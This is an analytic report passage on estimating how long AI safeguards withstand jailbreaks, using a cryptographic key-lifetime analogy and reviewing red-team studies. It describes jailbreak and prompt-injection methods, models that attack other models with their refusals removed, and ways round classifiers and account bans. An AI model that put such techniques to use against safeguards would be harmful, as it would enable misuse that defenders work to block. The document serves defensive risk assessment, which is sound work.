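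The required life also differs between attackers. In Commey's model, the chance that an attacker still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which attackers obtain one. This rate combines several routes, including theft, access through intermediaries and rival releases. Commey assumes a λ of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries. At that rate, they wait about 1.05 years on average, and about 9% still have no substitute after 30 months. Opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get, may have a rate close to zero.

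Well-funded attackers therefore shorten both lives, because they can pay for a break sooner and also find a substitute sooner. An opportunist with $2,000 is easier to stop, but developers may have to do so for years. A forecaster who combines the well-funded attackers' budget with the opportunist's required life will badly overstate the danger, because no real attacker has both. It is better to do the calculation separately for each group.

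Companies already use a version of this reasoning. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

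Williams and colleagues doubt that a rival's weaker safeguards make a developer's own unnecessary. Attackers may not know that the riskier model exists, or may find it hard to run. They may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone. If so, an equally capable free model reduces the value of breaking the safeguards but does not eliminate it, and R is longer than the open-weight lag suggests. There is also little evidence for judging individual cases. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

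Other attackers want to take over an agent, a model that someone has connected to their data or accounts so that it can act for them. Suppose that the business from the first section gives its customer-service assistant access to order records and the power to issue refunds. An attacker might send it a message with hidden instructions to reveal another customer's address. A free model of equal ability is no substitute, because it has no access to the records. For this kind of harm,

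required life = remaining time in deployment

The need for safeguards ends when the business shuts the agent down, moves it to another model or takes away its access to the records. If the business keeps the agent on the same model version for 40 months and the safeguards hold for 30, the agent will be exposed for the last ten. Better open-weight models only make this worse, because they give attackers stronger tools but no other way to get the records.

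C and B also need separate estimates here. The attacker may need only one trick that works reliably on this agent, which could cost much less than a universal jailbreak. The budget depends on what the agent can reach, so attackers spend more on an agent that can move money than on one that answers questions about opening hours. The same frozen model's safeguards can therefore last long enough in one product but not in another.

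### The example safety case

Clymer and colleagues model most of these quantities in the paper behind the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The paper presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. It measures effort in time instead of money.

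| In the formulas above | In the safety case | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Break cost | Safeguard evasion cost curve | How many harmful requests someone gets answered for a given time spent evading safeguards |
| Attacker budget | Willingness-to-pay distribution | How much time different novices would put into an attempt |
| Required life | Time-cost curve without the assistant | A novice's chance of success for a given time spent, using whatever else is available |
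| Cost-halving time | No counterpart | The developer repeats its tests instead of forecasting a trend |

The developer starts with a time-cost curve for an assistant that answers everything, and then delays each point on the curve by the time it takes to evade the safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to evade the safeguards for r requests, then

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

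Here p_open and p_safe are the chances of success without and with safeguards. The added risk from releasing the assistant, which the paper calls uplift, is

U = a × D × ∫ [p_safe(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, p_none is the chance of success without the assistant, and f describes how novices' willingness to spend time is distributed.

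This example uses invented numbers and counts only successes by novices who finish. A novice who gets 300 requests answered at ten a day finishes in 30 days and has a 20% chance of success. Half of novices would persist that long, so 10% of attempts succeed. If evading safeguards adds 60 days and only a tenth of novices would persist for 90, the success rate falls to 2%. It rises to 7% if better tools later cut the evasion time to 15 days and 35% of novices would persist for 45. If 1% would succeed without the assistant, its uplift has grown from one percentage point to six. A free model that then raised this baseline to 7% would reduce the uplift to zero and end the safeguards' required life.

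The risk therefore rises gradually as more novices find the effort worthwhile, whereas with a single attacker budget the safeguards would fail all at once on one date. The safety case still gives a date because the developer sets a threshold, T, for acceptable risk, and the attainable life ends when the estimated risk reaches T.

The evasion curves come from a red team that tries to get a set of harmful requests answered. Experts choose the requests to represent the route to harm, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Bans would interrupt this work, so they are not enforced in the main test. Instead, red-teamers are told when they would have lost an account, and a time penalty is added to their results. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the developer's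 identity checks and open a new account.

The developer keeps testing the safeguards after release. The red team may work for months, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could. If the developer predicts from these tests that risk will exceed T, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try, but a widely publicized one might well attract more people, which would leave less time. They also leave open what to do about harms that someone could cause within days.

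Clymer and colleagues call their uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also covers only about a month ahead, which may be enough for a developer who can change the safeguards at any time, but a business choosing a version for two years also needs an estimate of h. Some risk models do not yet include the effort of evading safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that attackers' access to a model's help depends on whether they can get round its safeguards, and that modelling this explicitly will matter more as safeguards improve.

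OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a less numerical form of the same idea. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it documents its reasons and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. One such condition could be that the break cost has fallen to a stated budget.

### Where a safeguard differs from a key

The arithmetic is the same for keys and safeguards, but several features of keys that make the forecast trustworthy are missing for safeguards.

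A key's security depends on a mathematical problem that people have studied for years. When Lenstra and Verheul wrote, DES had been public for over two decades and nobody had published an attack substantially faster than trying every key, so they could treat the effort of that search as the effort needed for a break. Safeguards don't depend on a comparable problem. A red team's easiest successful attack gives only an upper bound on the effort a break requires, because an easier attack may exist. This makes attainable life harder to estimate, and the estimates will tend to be too long. The lack of a well-studied problem probably also shortens the life itself, because it makes sudden breaks more likely. Lenstra and Verheul excluded systems that seemed prone to such breaks, so they would have excluded safeguards too.

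The search space for a key is known too. Someone who has tried a tenth of all DES keys has had a 10% chance of finding the right one, so even an unfinished search gives a precise result. But nobody can list all possible jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the experts' combinations were universal jailbreaks, against 6.3% of the random ones, an advantage no expert has in guessing a random key.

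Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those models, the researchers could give only a minimum cost for an attacker who searches as they did, and they left out methods that adapt to the target's responses. The unknown search space makes the life of safeguards much harder to estimate, though it does not by itself make them last longer or shorter.

Testers must also decide what counts as a break, because a jailbreak can give partial help, whereas an attacker either has a key or does not. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of harm. Clymer and colleagues require answers equivalent to those of an unrestricted model, which is a stricter test and should give a higher break cost for the same safeguards. This too only complicates the estimate, but a forecaster cannot take C from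 one study and h from another without checking that both studies counted the same thing as a break.

One published jailbreak serves every attacker, which shortens attainable life. Finding one person's DES key exposes only the messages encrypted with that key, and the next key takes just as much work. A universal jailbreak can work from any account, so one person pays to find it and others can copy it for almost nothing. The budget that matters may then belong to a hobbyist or a researcher who publishes the method without meaning any harm. In the earlier example, if someone like that would spend $32,000, the life falls from 30 months to six. (A new attack on a whole encryption system has the same effect, as the users of SIKE discovered.)

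Publishing a jailbreak also alerts the developer to it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because providers patch them, so they adapted the underlying techniques instead. A private jailbreak may stay useful for longer. The developer in the safety case therefore pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

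Attainable life is longer when the provider keeps control of the service. Someone who has copied an encrypted file can attack it in private with as many guesses as they can afford, whereas someone attacking a closed model must at some point send requests to its provider, which can record them, ban the account and retrain its filters. Each ban adds to the break cost. In the safety case, the developer also updates its models every 24 hours using the jailbreaks it has detected, so someone who finds a universal jailbreak may get only a few answers before it stops working. In the formula, an update that multiplies the break cost by k adds h × log₂(k) to the life, so quadrupling the cost adds a year if h is six months. But updates also make the life harder to forecast, because the break cost no longer follows a smooth curve and depends on how long the developer keeps making them.

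A provider can also shorten the required life by ending the exposure altogether. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the provider of a closed model that proves too dangerous can restrict access or decommission it. Unlike a copied encrypted file, a refusal contains nothing for an attacker to store and unlock later. A jailbreak discovered after the model is decommissioned therefore can't be used on it, unless someone has stolen the weights. In this respect, safeguards are more like the login keys of the previous section than keys that protect secrets.

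Attackers can get around both keys and safeguards without breaking them. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that, in their experience, nearly all failures came from badly designed protocols or poor passwords, not short keys. They gave the example of a nine-character random password, which protects a long encryption key on the same computer about as well as DES would. An attacker might likewise steal a model's weights or take over the account of a customer with fewer restrictions. Either could cost less than a jailbreak, in which case the safeguards would fail sooner than the formula predicts.

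## Experiments with stronger attackers and an unchanged target

The cost-halving time depends on how much attackers gain from better tools while the safeguards stay the same. Researchers can estimate this gain without waiting years for better tools by having weak and strong attackers work on the same target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 600 pairs of models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*.

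### 22 attackers and 29 targets

Panfilov and colleagues had 22 language models attack 29 targets. The attackers tried to get the targets to answer 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with up to 25 tries at each request. The researchers used published attack methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, and counted the most successful method for each pair of attacker and target. A separate model judged which attempts had worked.

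The attackers were all open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Models with safety training tend to refuse to take part in an attack, which would make a capable model look like a weak attacker, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals. The targets, which kept their safety training, came from the same families and also included closed models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The results for each target show how one unchanged model fares against attackers of very different ability.

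The researchers measured attackers' ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its test score, reaching about 0.62 out of 1 for the strongest attacker. Scores on the social-science questions predicted success better than scores on the science and engineering questions. The researchers suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion and psychological insight, which developers seldom test for.

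The study first appeared in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* and covered more than 500 pairs. The February 2026 revision added pairs and changed "Laws" in the title to "Trends".

### The capability gap and the fitted curve

To compare an attacker with a target, Panfilov and colleagues first convert each model's score to log-odds. For a score p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, then

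capability gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

An attacker that scores 0.62 has log-odds of 0.49, and a target that scores 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The gap is negative whenever the target is more capable than the attacker.

The researchers also tried simpler definitions. The difference between the scores fitted the results slightly worse than log-odds did, and the ratio of the scores fitted slightly better. They still preferred log-odds because a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 probably reflects a bigger improvement than a rise from 0.20 to 0.30, and they expect this to matter more as models approach the top of the scale.

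For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the log-odds of a successful attack to the capability gap. They then took the median line across targets, leaving out four that fitted badly. The revised study gives the parameters as k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Read as a slope and an intercept, these give

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker exactly as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests.

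That figure is probably too low, because b does not seem to be an intercept. The first version gave k = 1.5 and b = −0.7, and it also listed the separate fit for every target. Most of the listed intercepts are positive, and their median, without the four excluded targets, is about +1.2. The quantity that does have a median of about −0.7 is the gap at which each target's line crosses 50%. If b is this crossing point, the formula should be

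log-odds of success = 1.73 × (gap + 0.79)

and an equally capable attacker succeeds on about 80% of requests. This agrees better with the researchers' own description, in which an attacker is "highly effective" as long as it at least matches its target.

Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast what happens when the attacker stays the same and the targets improve. For a hypothetical human red-teamer with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, the curve predicts less and less success as models pass that score. This forecast assumes that a person's exam score is related to their skill at jailbreaking. A frozen model is the opposite case, because its score stays fixed while the attackers' scores rise. For a frozen target that scores 0.80, the two formulas predict the following success rates.

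| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Success if b is an intercept | Success if b is the 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −0.90 | 9% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 31% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 65% | 94% |

At a gap of −0.90, the lines fitted separately to the closed models o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro give success rates between 32% and 62%. The last column is therefore much closer to the data than the one before it.

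The second and third rows are extrapolations whichever formula is right. The strongest attacker scored about 0.62, so the study did not test one that scores 0.80 or 0.90. Every closed model in the study was also more capable than every attacker. The part of the curve that matters most for an ageing closed model, where attackers have become more capable than it, therefore comes entirely from experiments on open-weight targets.

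### Forecasting from the slope alone

A forecaster with a release-day test does not need to settle what b means. For a frozen target, the target's score and its safety training are both fixed, so they drop out when one compares two dates:

later log-odds of success = measured log-odds + k × rise in the attacker's log-odds score

Suppose an attacker scoring 0.62 succeeds on 5% of requests on release day. With a slope of 1.73, an attacker scoring 0.80 would succeed on about 20%, and one scoring 0.90 on about 50%. The odds of success double each time the log-odds of the attacker's score rise by 0.40, which is about the increase from a score of 0.62 to 0.71.

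However, the slope differs a good deal between targets, ranging in the first version from 0.92 for o3-mini to 2.31 for a small Qwen model. With o3's slope of 1.01, the 5% in the example would become 12% and then 23%, so the safeguards would decline much more slowly. The four OpenAI and Google reasoning models in the study (o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) all have slopes below 1.2, which might be good news for the models people most want to protect. But the fits for these four are among the loosest in the study, with the gap accounting for only about half of the variation in the log-odds of success.

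Panfilov and colleagues tested the attackers without letting them reason step by step, but for closed targets they used published scores, which usually come from more favourable conditions. This makes the closed targets look further ahead of the attackers than they were. Comparisons between two of the study's attackers are unaffected, but if someone compares a new model's published score of 0.90 with the study's 0.62, part of the difference will come from how the two were tested.

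This curve also can't be used directly in the formula for attainable life, which needs the price of a universal jailbreak. The curve predicts only how often an attacker gets an answer to a single request. The price might fall in proportion as those odds rise, but the study does not test this.

New attack methods have a different effect from stronger attackers. When the researchers fitted PAIR and Crescendo separately, the slopes were nearly the same, but the more successful method shifted the whole curve to the left, so a less capable attacker could do equally well. PAIR was more successful across all attacker-target pairs, although Crescendo did better against the more robust targets. A method published after a model's release would presumably shift the curve in the same way, and the capability gap can't be used to predict that shift. The gap also doesn't account for a weak model that someone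 has trained specially to attack others. The researchers mention this limitation but add that such models have so far often done poorly against newer targets.

### Four models that held out

Panfilov and colleagues left four targets out of the median: the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. These models resisted attacks far better than their test scores would suggest. According to the models' separate fits, an equally capable attacker would succeed on about 2% of requests against the two smaller Llama 2 models, 5% against the largest and 14% against Llama 3 8B.

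The researchers attribute this to heavy safety tuning. For most targets, MMLU-Pro scores roughly indicate the ability to resist an attack, but these four had protection that their general ability does not reflect. An equally capable attacker would succeed about 54% of the time against Vicuna-7B, a model of similar size and age, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that such old models were too weak to give a useful harmful answer.

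The study's most encouraging result for the durability of safeguards came from the smallest Llama 2 model. According to the line fitted to that model's results, an attacker would succeed on half of the requests only if its odds of answering a test question correctly were about 34 times the model's. The researchers conclude that heavy safety tuning can extend a system's lifespan. Not all of Meta's later models were as resistant, however. Against the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3, an attacker as capable as the target would succeed on roughly 80% of requests, about the same as for the median target.

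The exceptions also show that the median curve can be far off for an individual model. For the smallest Llama 2, nearly half of the observed success rates fell outside the range that was supposed to contain 95% of them, even though the researchers had fitted the line to that model. A forecaster who knew only the model's MMLU-Pro score would have done much worse, but testing the model on release day would have shown that it was unusual.

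### Why a target's own capability predicts so little

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' robustness to attacks people had devised in a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means general capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on another large public competition, also found that attack success rates varied widely among models with similar GPQA scores.

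This seems to conflict with Panfilov and colleagues, who found that more capable targets were harder to break. When they plotted the best attack result on each target against the target's MMLU-Pro score, a simple curve fit with an R² of 0.80. But they had left out the four early Llama models, whose level of safety training did not match their capability. They also gave every target the same safety instructions, which removes one of the differences between real products. Their targets ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to o3, and an effect of capability is easier to detect over so wide a range.

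The attackers also differed. Those in the competition were people, who could outwit small and large models by similar means. The grid used language models that scored at most 0.62, and many of them may have been too weak to succeed against o3.

The institute says the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources developers put into them. It also says a more capable model can be easier to attack if the defences around it do not keep up, for instance when a monitoring model is too weak to follow an exchange that the main model can. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer's next model will be safer than its last.

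For a frozen model, that question has already been answered, because its mixture of capability and safety training will be the same next year. Apart from the filters around the model, only the attackers can change. The finding of 0.097 concerns differences between targets, so it does not contradict the finding that a stronger attacker succeeds more often against a given target. But the 0.097 finding does mean that nobody should use the median curve to guess how robust a particular model is to begin with.

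### Reasoning models as attackers

The attackers in the capability-gap study are now old. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment with much stronger ones. The experiment tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, as in the earlier example of the customer-service assistant. Four Gemini models of increasing capability, all using extended reasoning, attacked the same seven targets.

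Each of the 100 scenarios had a specific action unrelated to the user's request, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out that action. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 tries.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
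| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Average of all seven targets | 58% | 58% | 61% | 77% |

The other three targets were open-weight models, and even the weakest attacker succeeded against them more than 90% of the time.

The average hardly changed across the first three attackers, then jumped with the fourth. Someone who had tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the three Flash models as attackers would have recorded no successful attacks and could not have extrapolated the 13%. Where the success rates leave room to see a change, the results look much like the curve from the earlier study. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker multiplied the odds of success by about five against both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by about four against Gemini 3.6 Flash. These multiples are rough because there were only 100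 scenarios.

Attackers using open-weight models succeeded less often. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are good at prompt injection also tend to be good at other kinds of hacking, since Gemini 4 Argon also scored by far the highest on a test of exploiting software flaws. The two skills are not closely linked among the weaker attackers. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on that test and Kimi K3 only 32%, yet they succeeded about equally often against Gemini 4 Argon.

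An attacker's experience can matter as much as which model it uses. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, 65% of attacks succeeded if the attacker started each scenario with no record of what had worked before, compared with 95% if it could build up such a record as it went along. Attackers keep gaining experience with a frozen model for as long as it stays in service, and a short test on release day would miss most of the effect of that experience.

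In these tests, the researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that normally surround Gemini, so the success rates are weak evidence of what an attacker would achieve against the finished product. They left those defences on in a smaller test with a different set of 80 scenarios. GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of them within 25 tries, while an older published attack succeeded in two.

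The researchers also report that attacks reused from a human red-teaming competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This fits the forecast that a fixed human attacker will succeed less often as models improve. It also shows that relying on old human attacks to test a new model is risky, because Gemini 4 Argon still found successful attacks against every target.

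*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that off-the-shelf reasoning models can jailbreak other models. Four reasoning models were each given 70 harmful requests and held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, without further human help. Three judge models scored the answers, and only detailed guidance that a layperson could follow counted as a success. For all but two requests, at least one attacker succeeded against at least one target. The same requests almost never worked when put to the targets directly.

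As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a fully harmful answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%. Qwen3 is a large model, but it often revealed its plans to the target, and it sometimes strayed from its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. General capability is therefore only a rough guide to attacking skill. Hagendorff and colleagues had not removed the attackers' refusals, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation after detecting that the jailbreak had succeeded. An attacker without these refusals might have obtained more harmful answers.

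The targets differed just as much. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a fully harmful answer to two of the 70 requests, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 63. All of these models were in wide use at the same time, so the age of the attackers' tools cannot explain the difference. The researchers expect each new generation of reasoning models to be useful for attacking the safeguards of earlier ones, which they call "alignment regression". Their experiment does not measure how fast this regression happens, because all four attackers date from about the same time.

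### More tries and more computation

An attacker can also make more tries with the same tools. According to Panfilov and colleagues, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that the success rate follows a power law in the number of tries. If every request were equally hard, the share of requests still unanswered would instead fall exponentially. At the 1% chance per try in the earlier example, about 0.004% would remain unanswered after 1,000 tries.

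Real requests are not equally hard. Suppose, to take a simple case, that the chance of success per try is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the requests. The average share still unanswered after N tries is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1/(N + 1)

or about 1% after 100 tries and 0.1% after 1,000. The attacker gets the easy answers early, and the requests that remain are the hard ones, so each further gain takes many more tries. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) derived how exponential progress on individual requests can add up to a power law overall. In practice, a forecaster who tests a model with a few tries and then assumes the same chance for every request will expect the remaining resistance to disappear much too soon.

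More tries can still make a large difference. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, attackers could make up to 320 tries. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, going from 150 tries to 320 raised the success rate from 13% to 34% against Gemini 4 Argon itself, and from 66% to 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The odds of success rose three- to fivefold, nearly as much as they did when Gemini 4 Argon replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker. If computing becomes cheaper, the same budget buys more tries, so a frozen model can become easier to break even if attackers' models stop improving, though account bans reduce this effect.

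*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), from the research group FAR.AI, warns against drawing strong conclusions from experiments that fix the amount of computation, because giving the attacker or the defender more could drastically change how often attacks succeed. Its experiments varied the computation on both sides. Its published version reports that success rose smoothly as attackers spent more computation, even against models trained on examples of attacks. In all the models studied, extra computation helped the attack more than it helped this kind of training. The researchers think larger models might eventually give the defence the advantage.

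A frozen model would not benefit from that change, because its training is over. Its provider has one way to use more computation without altering the weights, which is to let the model reason longer before it answers. Panfilov and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which longer reasoning made attacks less successful. But it would also make every ordinary answer slower and more expensive, and customers who had built products around the old behaviour might not welcome it.

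High success rates can also hide large differences in how many queries an attack needs. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested TEMPEST, an automated attack published eight months earlier, on ten models with 100 harmful requests each. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against the smallest model, with 12 billion parameters, and against two of the largest, with 675 billion and a trillion. Some of the other models resisted better, and attacks on those took 10 to 27 times as many queries but usually still succeeded.

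## Measured hours and dollars needed to break deployed safeguards

A forecast of how long safeguards can last starts from the time and money needed to break them today. Testers have timed people looking for a universal jailbreak on deployed models, and have added up the money spent on queries in automated searches. Their results range from 10 minutes to 100 hours, and from $24 to more than $14,000. Much of that range comes from real differences between models, but some of it comes from what the testers chose to count.

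### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, by having an expert search for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, which succeeded on 98% of requests. The second took over seven hours and required a new attack, which succeeded on 89%. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of defence, including better safety training, real-time monitoring, and companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

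This 40-fold rise is a difference between two models, so it doesn't show how the time needed to break either one changed afterwards. That time should fall for a frozen model, and reading the rise as a trend would wrongly imply that it doubles every five weeks. The 10-minute result suggests how it falls. The expert was fast because someone else had already found and published the attack, so the same test might have taken much longer before then.

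The institute also found large differences between models available at about the same time. For biological misuse, its experts needed 30 minutes to break one company's recent model and about 10 times as long to break another's. They needed 20 minutes for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one. On a single model, they needed five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request.

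That last comparison matters most for a forecast because it means that one model can have several break costs. At the earlier example's six-month cost-halving time, a 30-fold difference in cost corresponds to about 29 months of attainable life. According to the institute, some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, cover only one category of request. Categories with few innocent uses may also be easier to defend, since strict filters inconvenience fewer people. Coverage can have gaps even within a category, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

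To convert these times into a break cost, a forecaster has to multiply them by the expert's hourly rate. At an assumed $200 an hour, 10 minutes cost $33 and seven hours cost $1,400, so the attacker with $2,000 in the earlier example could afford to break either model. But that attacker would have to find someone with the skills of the institute's red team who was willing to do the work. Davies and the rest of the team had been attacking models for two years. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but it doesn't estimate how much longer.

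The institute's success rates also measure only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them. Because the institute does not name the two models, nobody else can repeat the timed attack on them.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published much larger tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a competition to break an early version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

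None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. A response counted as an answer only if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants had some advantages over real attackers, because they received a description of the defences and, for most of the competition, feedback on which of their answers had passed.

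The early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it too strict for a commercial product. Its successor raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but Sharma and colleagues tested it mainly with automated attacks. The result also depends on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest of the ten, while only four answered the hardest.

Anthropic's total of 4,720 hours is about 600 times the UK institute's figure, but the two are not directly comparable. The institute reports how long its experts took to succeed, while Anthropic reports the combined time of many people who failed, about 26 hours for each active participant. A statistical rule of thumb allows a better comparison: if N hours of searching produce no success, one can be 95% confident that successes average at least N/3 hours apart. The competition therefore suggests an average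 of at least 1,600 hours per universal jailbreak, or 1,100 if the true total was at the low end of the interval. This holds only for searchers of similar skill and motivation. The programme paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

Some later testers did succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the filters on eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. The last column gives the number of jailbreaks that answered all eight.

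| Filters | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter backed by a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

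The successful testers reported the 27 hours for themselves, so the figure excludes time spent by everyone who failed. Testers of the production version made about 114 attempts an hour. If those who attacked the oldest version worked at the same pace, their 695,000 attempts took about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 hours for each of the four universal jailbreaks. At $200 an hour, 27 hours cost $5,400 and 1,500 hours cost $300,000. An attacker who already has the skills of the best testers can expect a cost near the lower figure, while one who must hire people without knowing which of them will succeed faces a cost closer to the higher one.

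The production version has the best record in the table. In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and the filter refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But a single discovery is weak evidence of improvement. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

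The "none" in the third row, for the two-stage filter, covers only the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the filter, with substantial effort and automated tools. Paid volunteers had missed them in hundreds of thousands of attempts. A forecaster who used the programme's result to estimate the effort needed to break the filter would have left out the most important attackers.

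### How the AI Security Leaderboard prices a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard names the models and gives the dollar cost of breaking each one's safeguards, including $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are averages. Timm and colleagues divided the amount spent on a random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, so the researchers also modelled how much someone would spend before finding the first.

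They put the 1,500 combinations of attack techniques described earlier through three rounds of testing. In the first, they tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. Those that worked on at least half of a domain's requests went on to 24 new ones, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to the last round.

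The modelled attacker takes a shorter route. This person picks combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests, dropping it if fewer than four succeed. Any that survive go through a longer test of 103 requests in total, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

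cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V/W) × r

Here c is the average price of one query, and s is the average chance that a combination survives the first eight queries. V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the expected number that pass both tests, so the attacker must go through V/W combinations on average. The factor r is 1 when the successful combinations are all different and rises when they resemble one another.

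Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query costs five cents and a tenth of the combinations pass the short test. The attacker then uses an average of 17.5 queries per combination, which cost about 88 cents. If 20 out of 1,000 combinations would pass both tests, the attacker tries 50 on average and spends about $44. If r is 2, the total rises to about $88.

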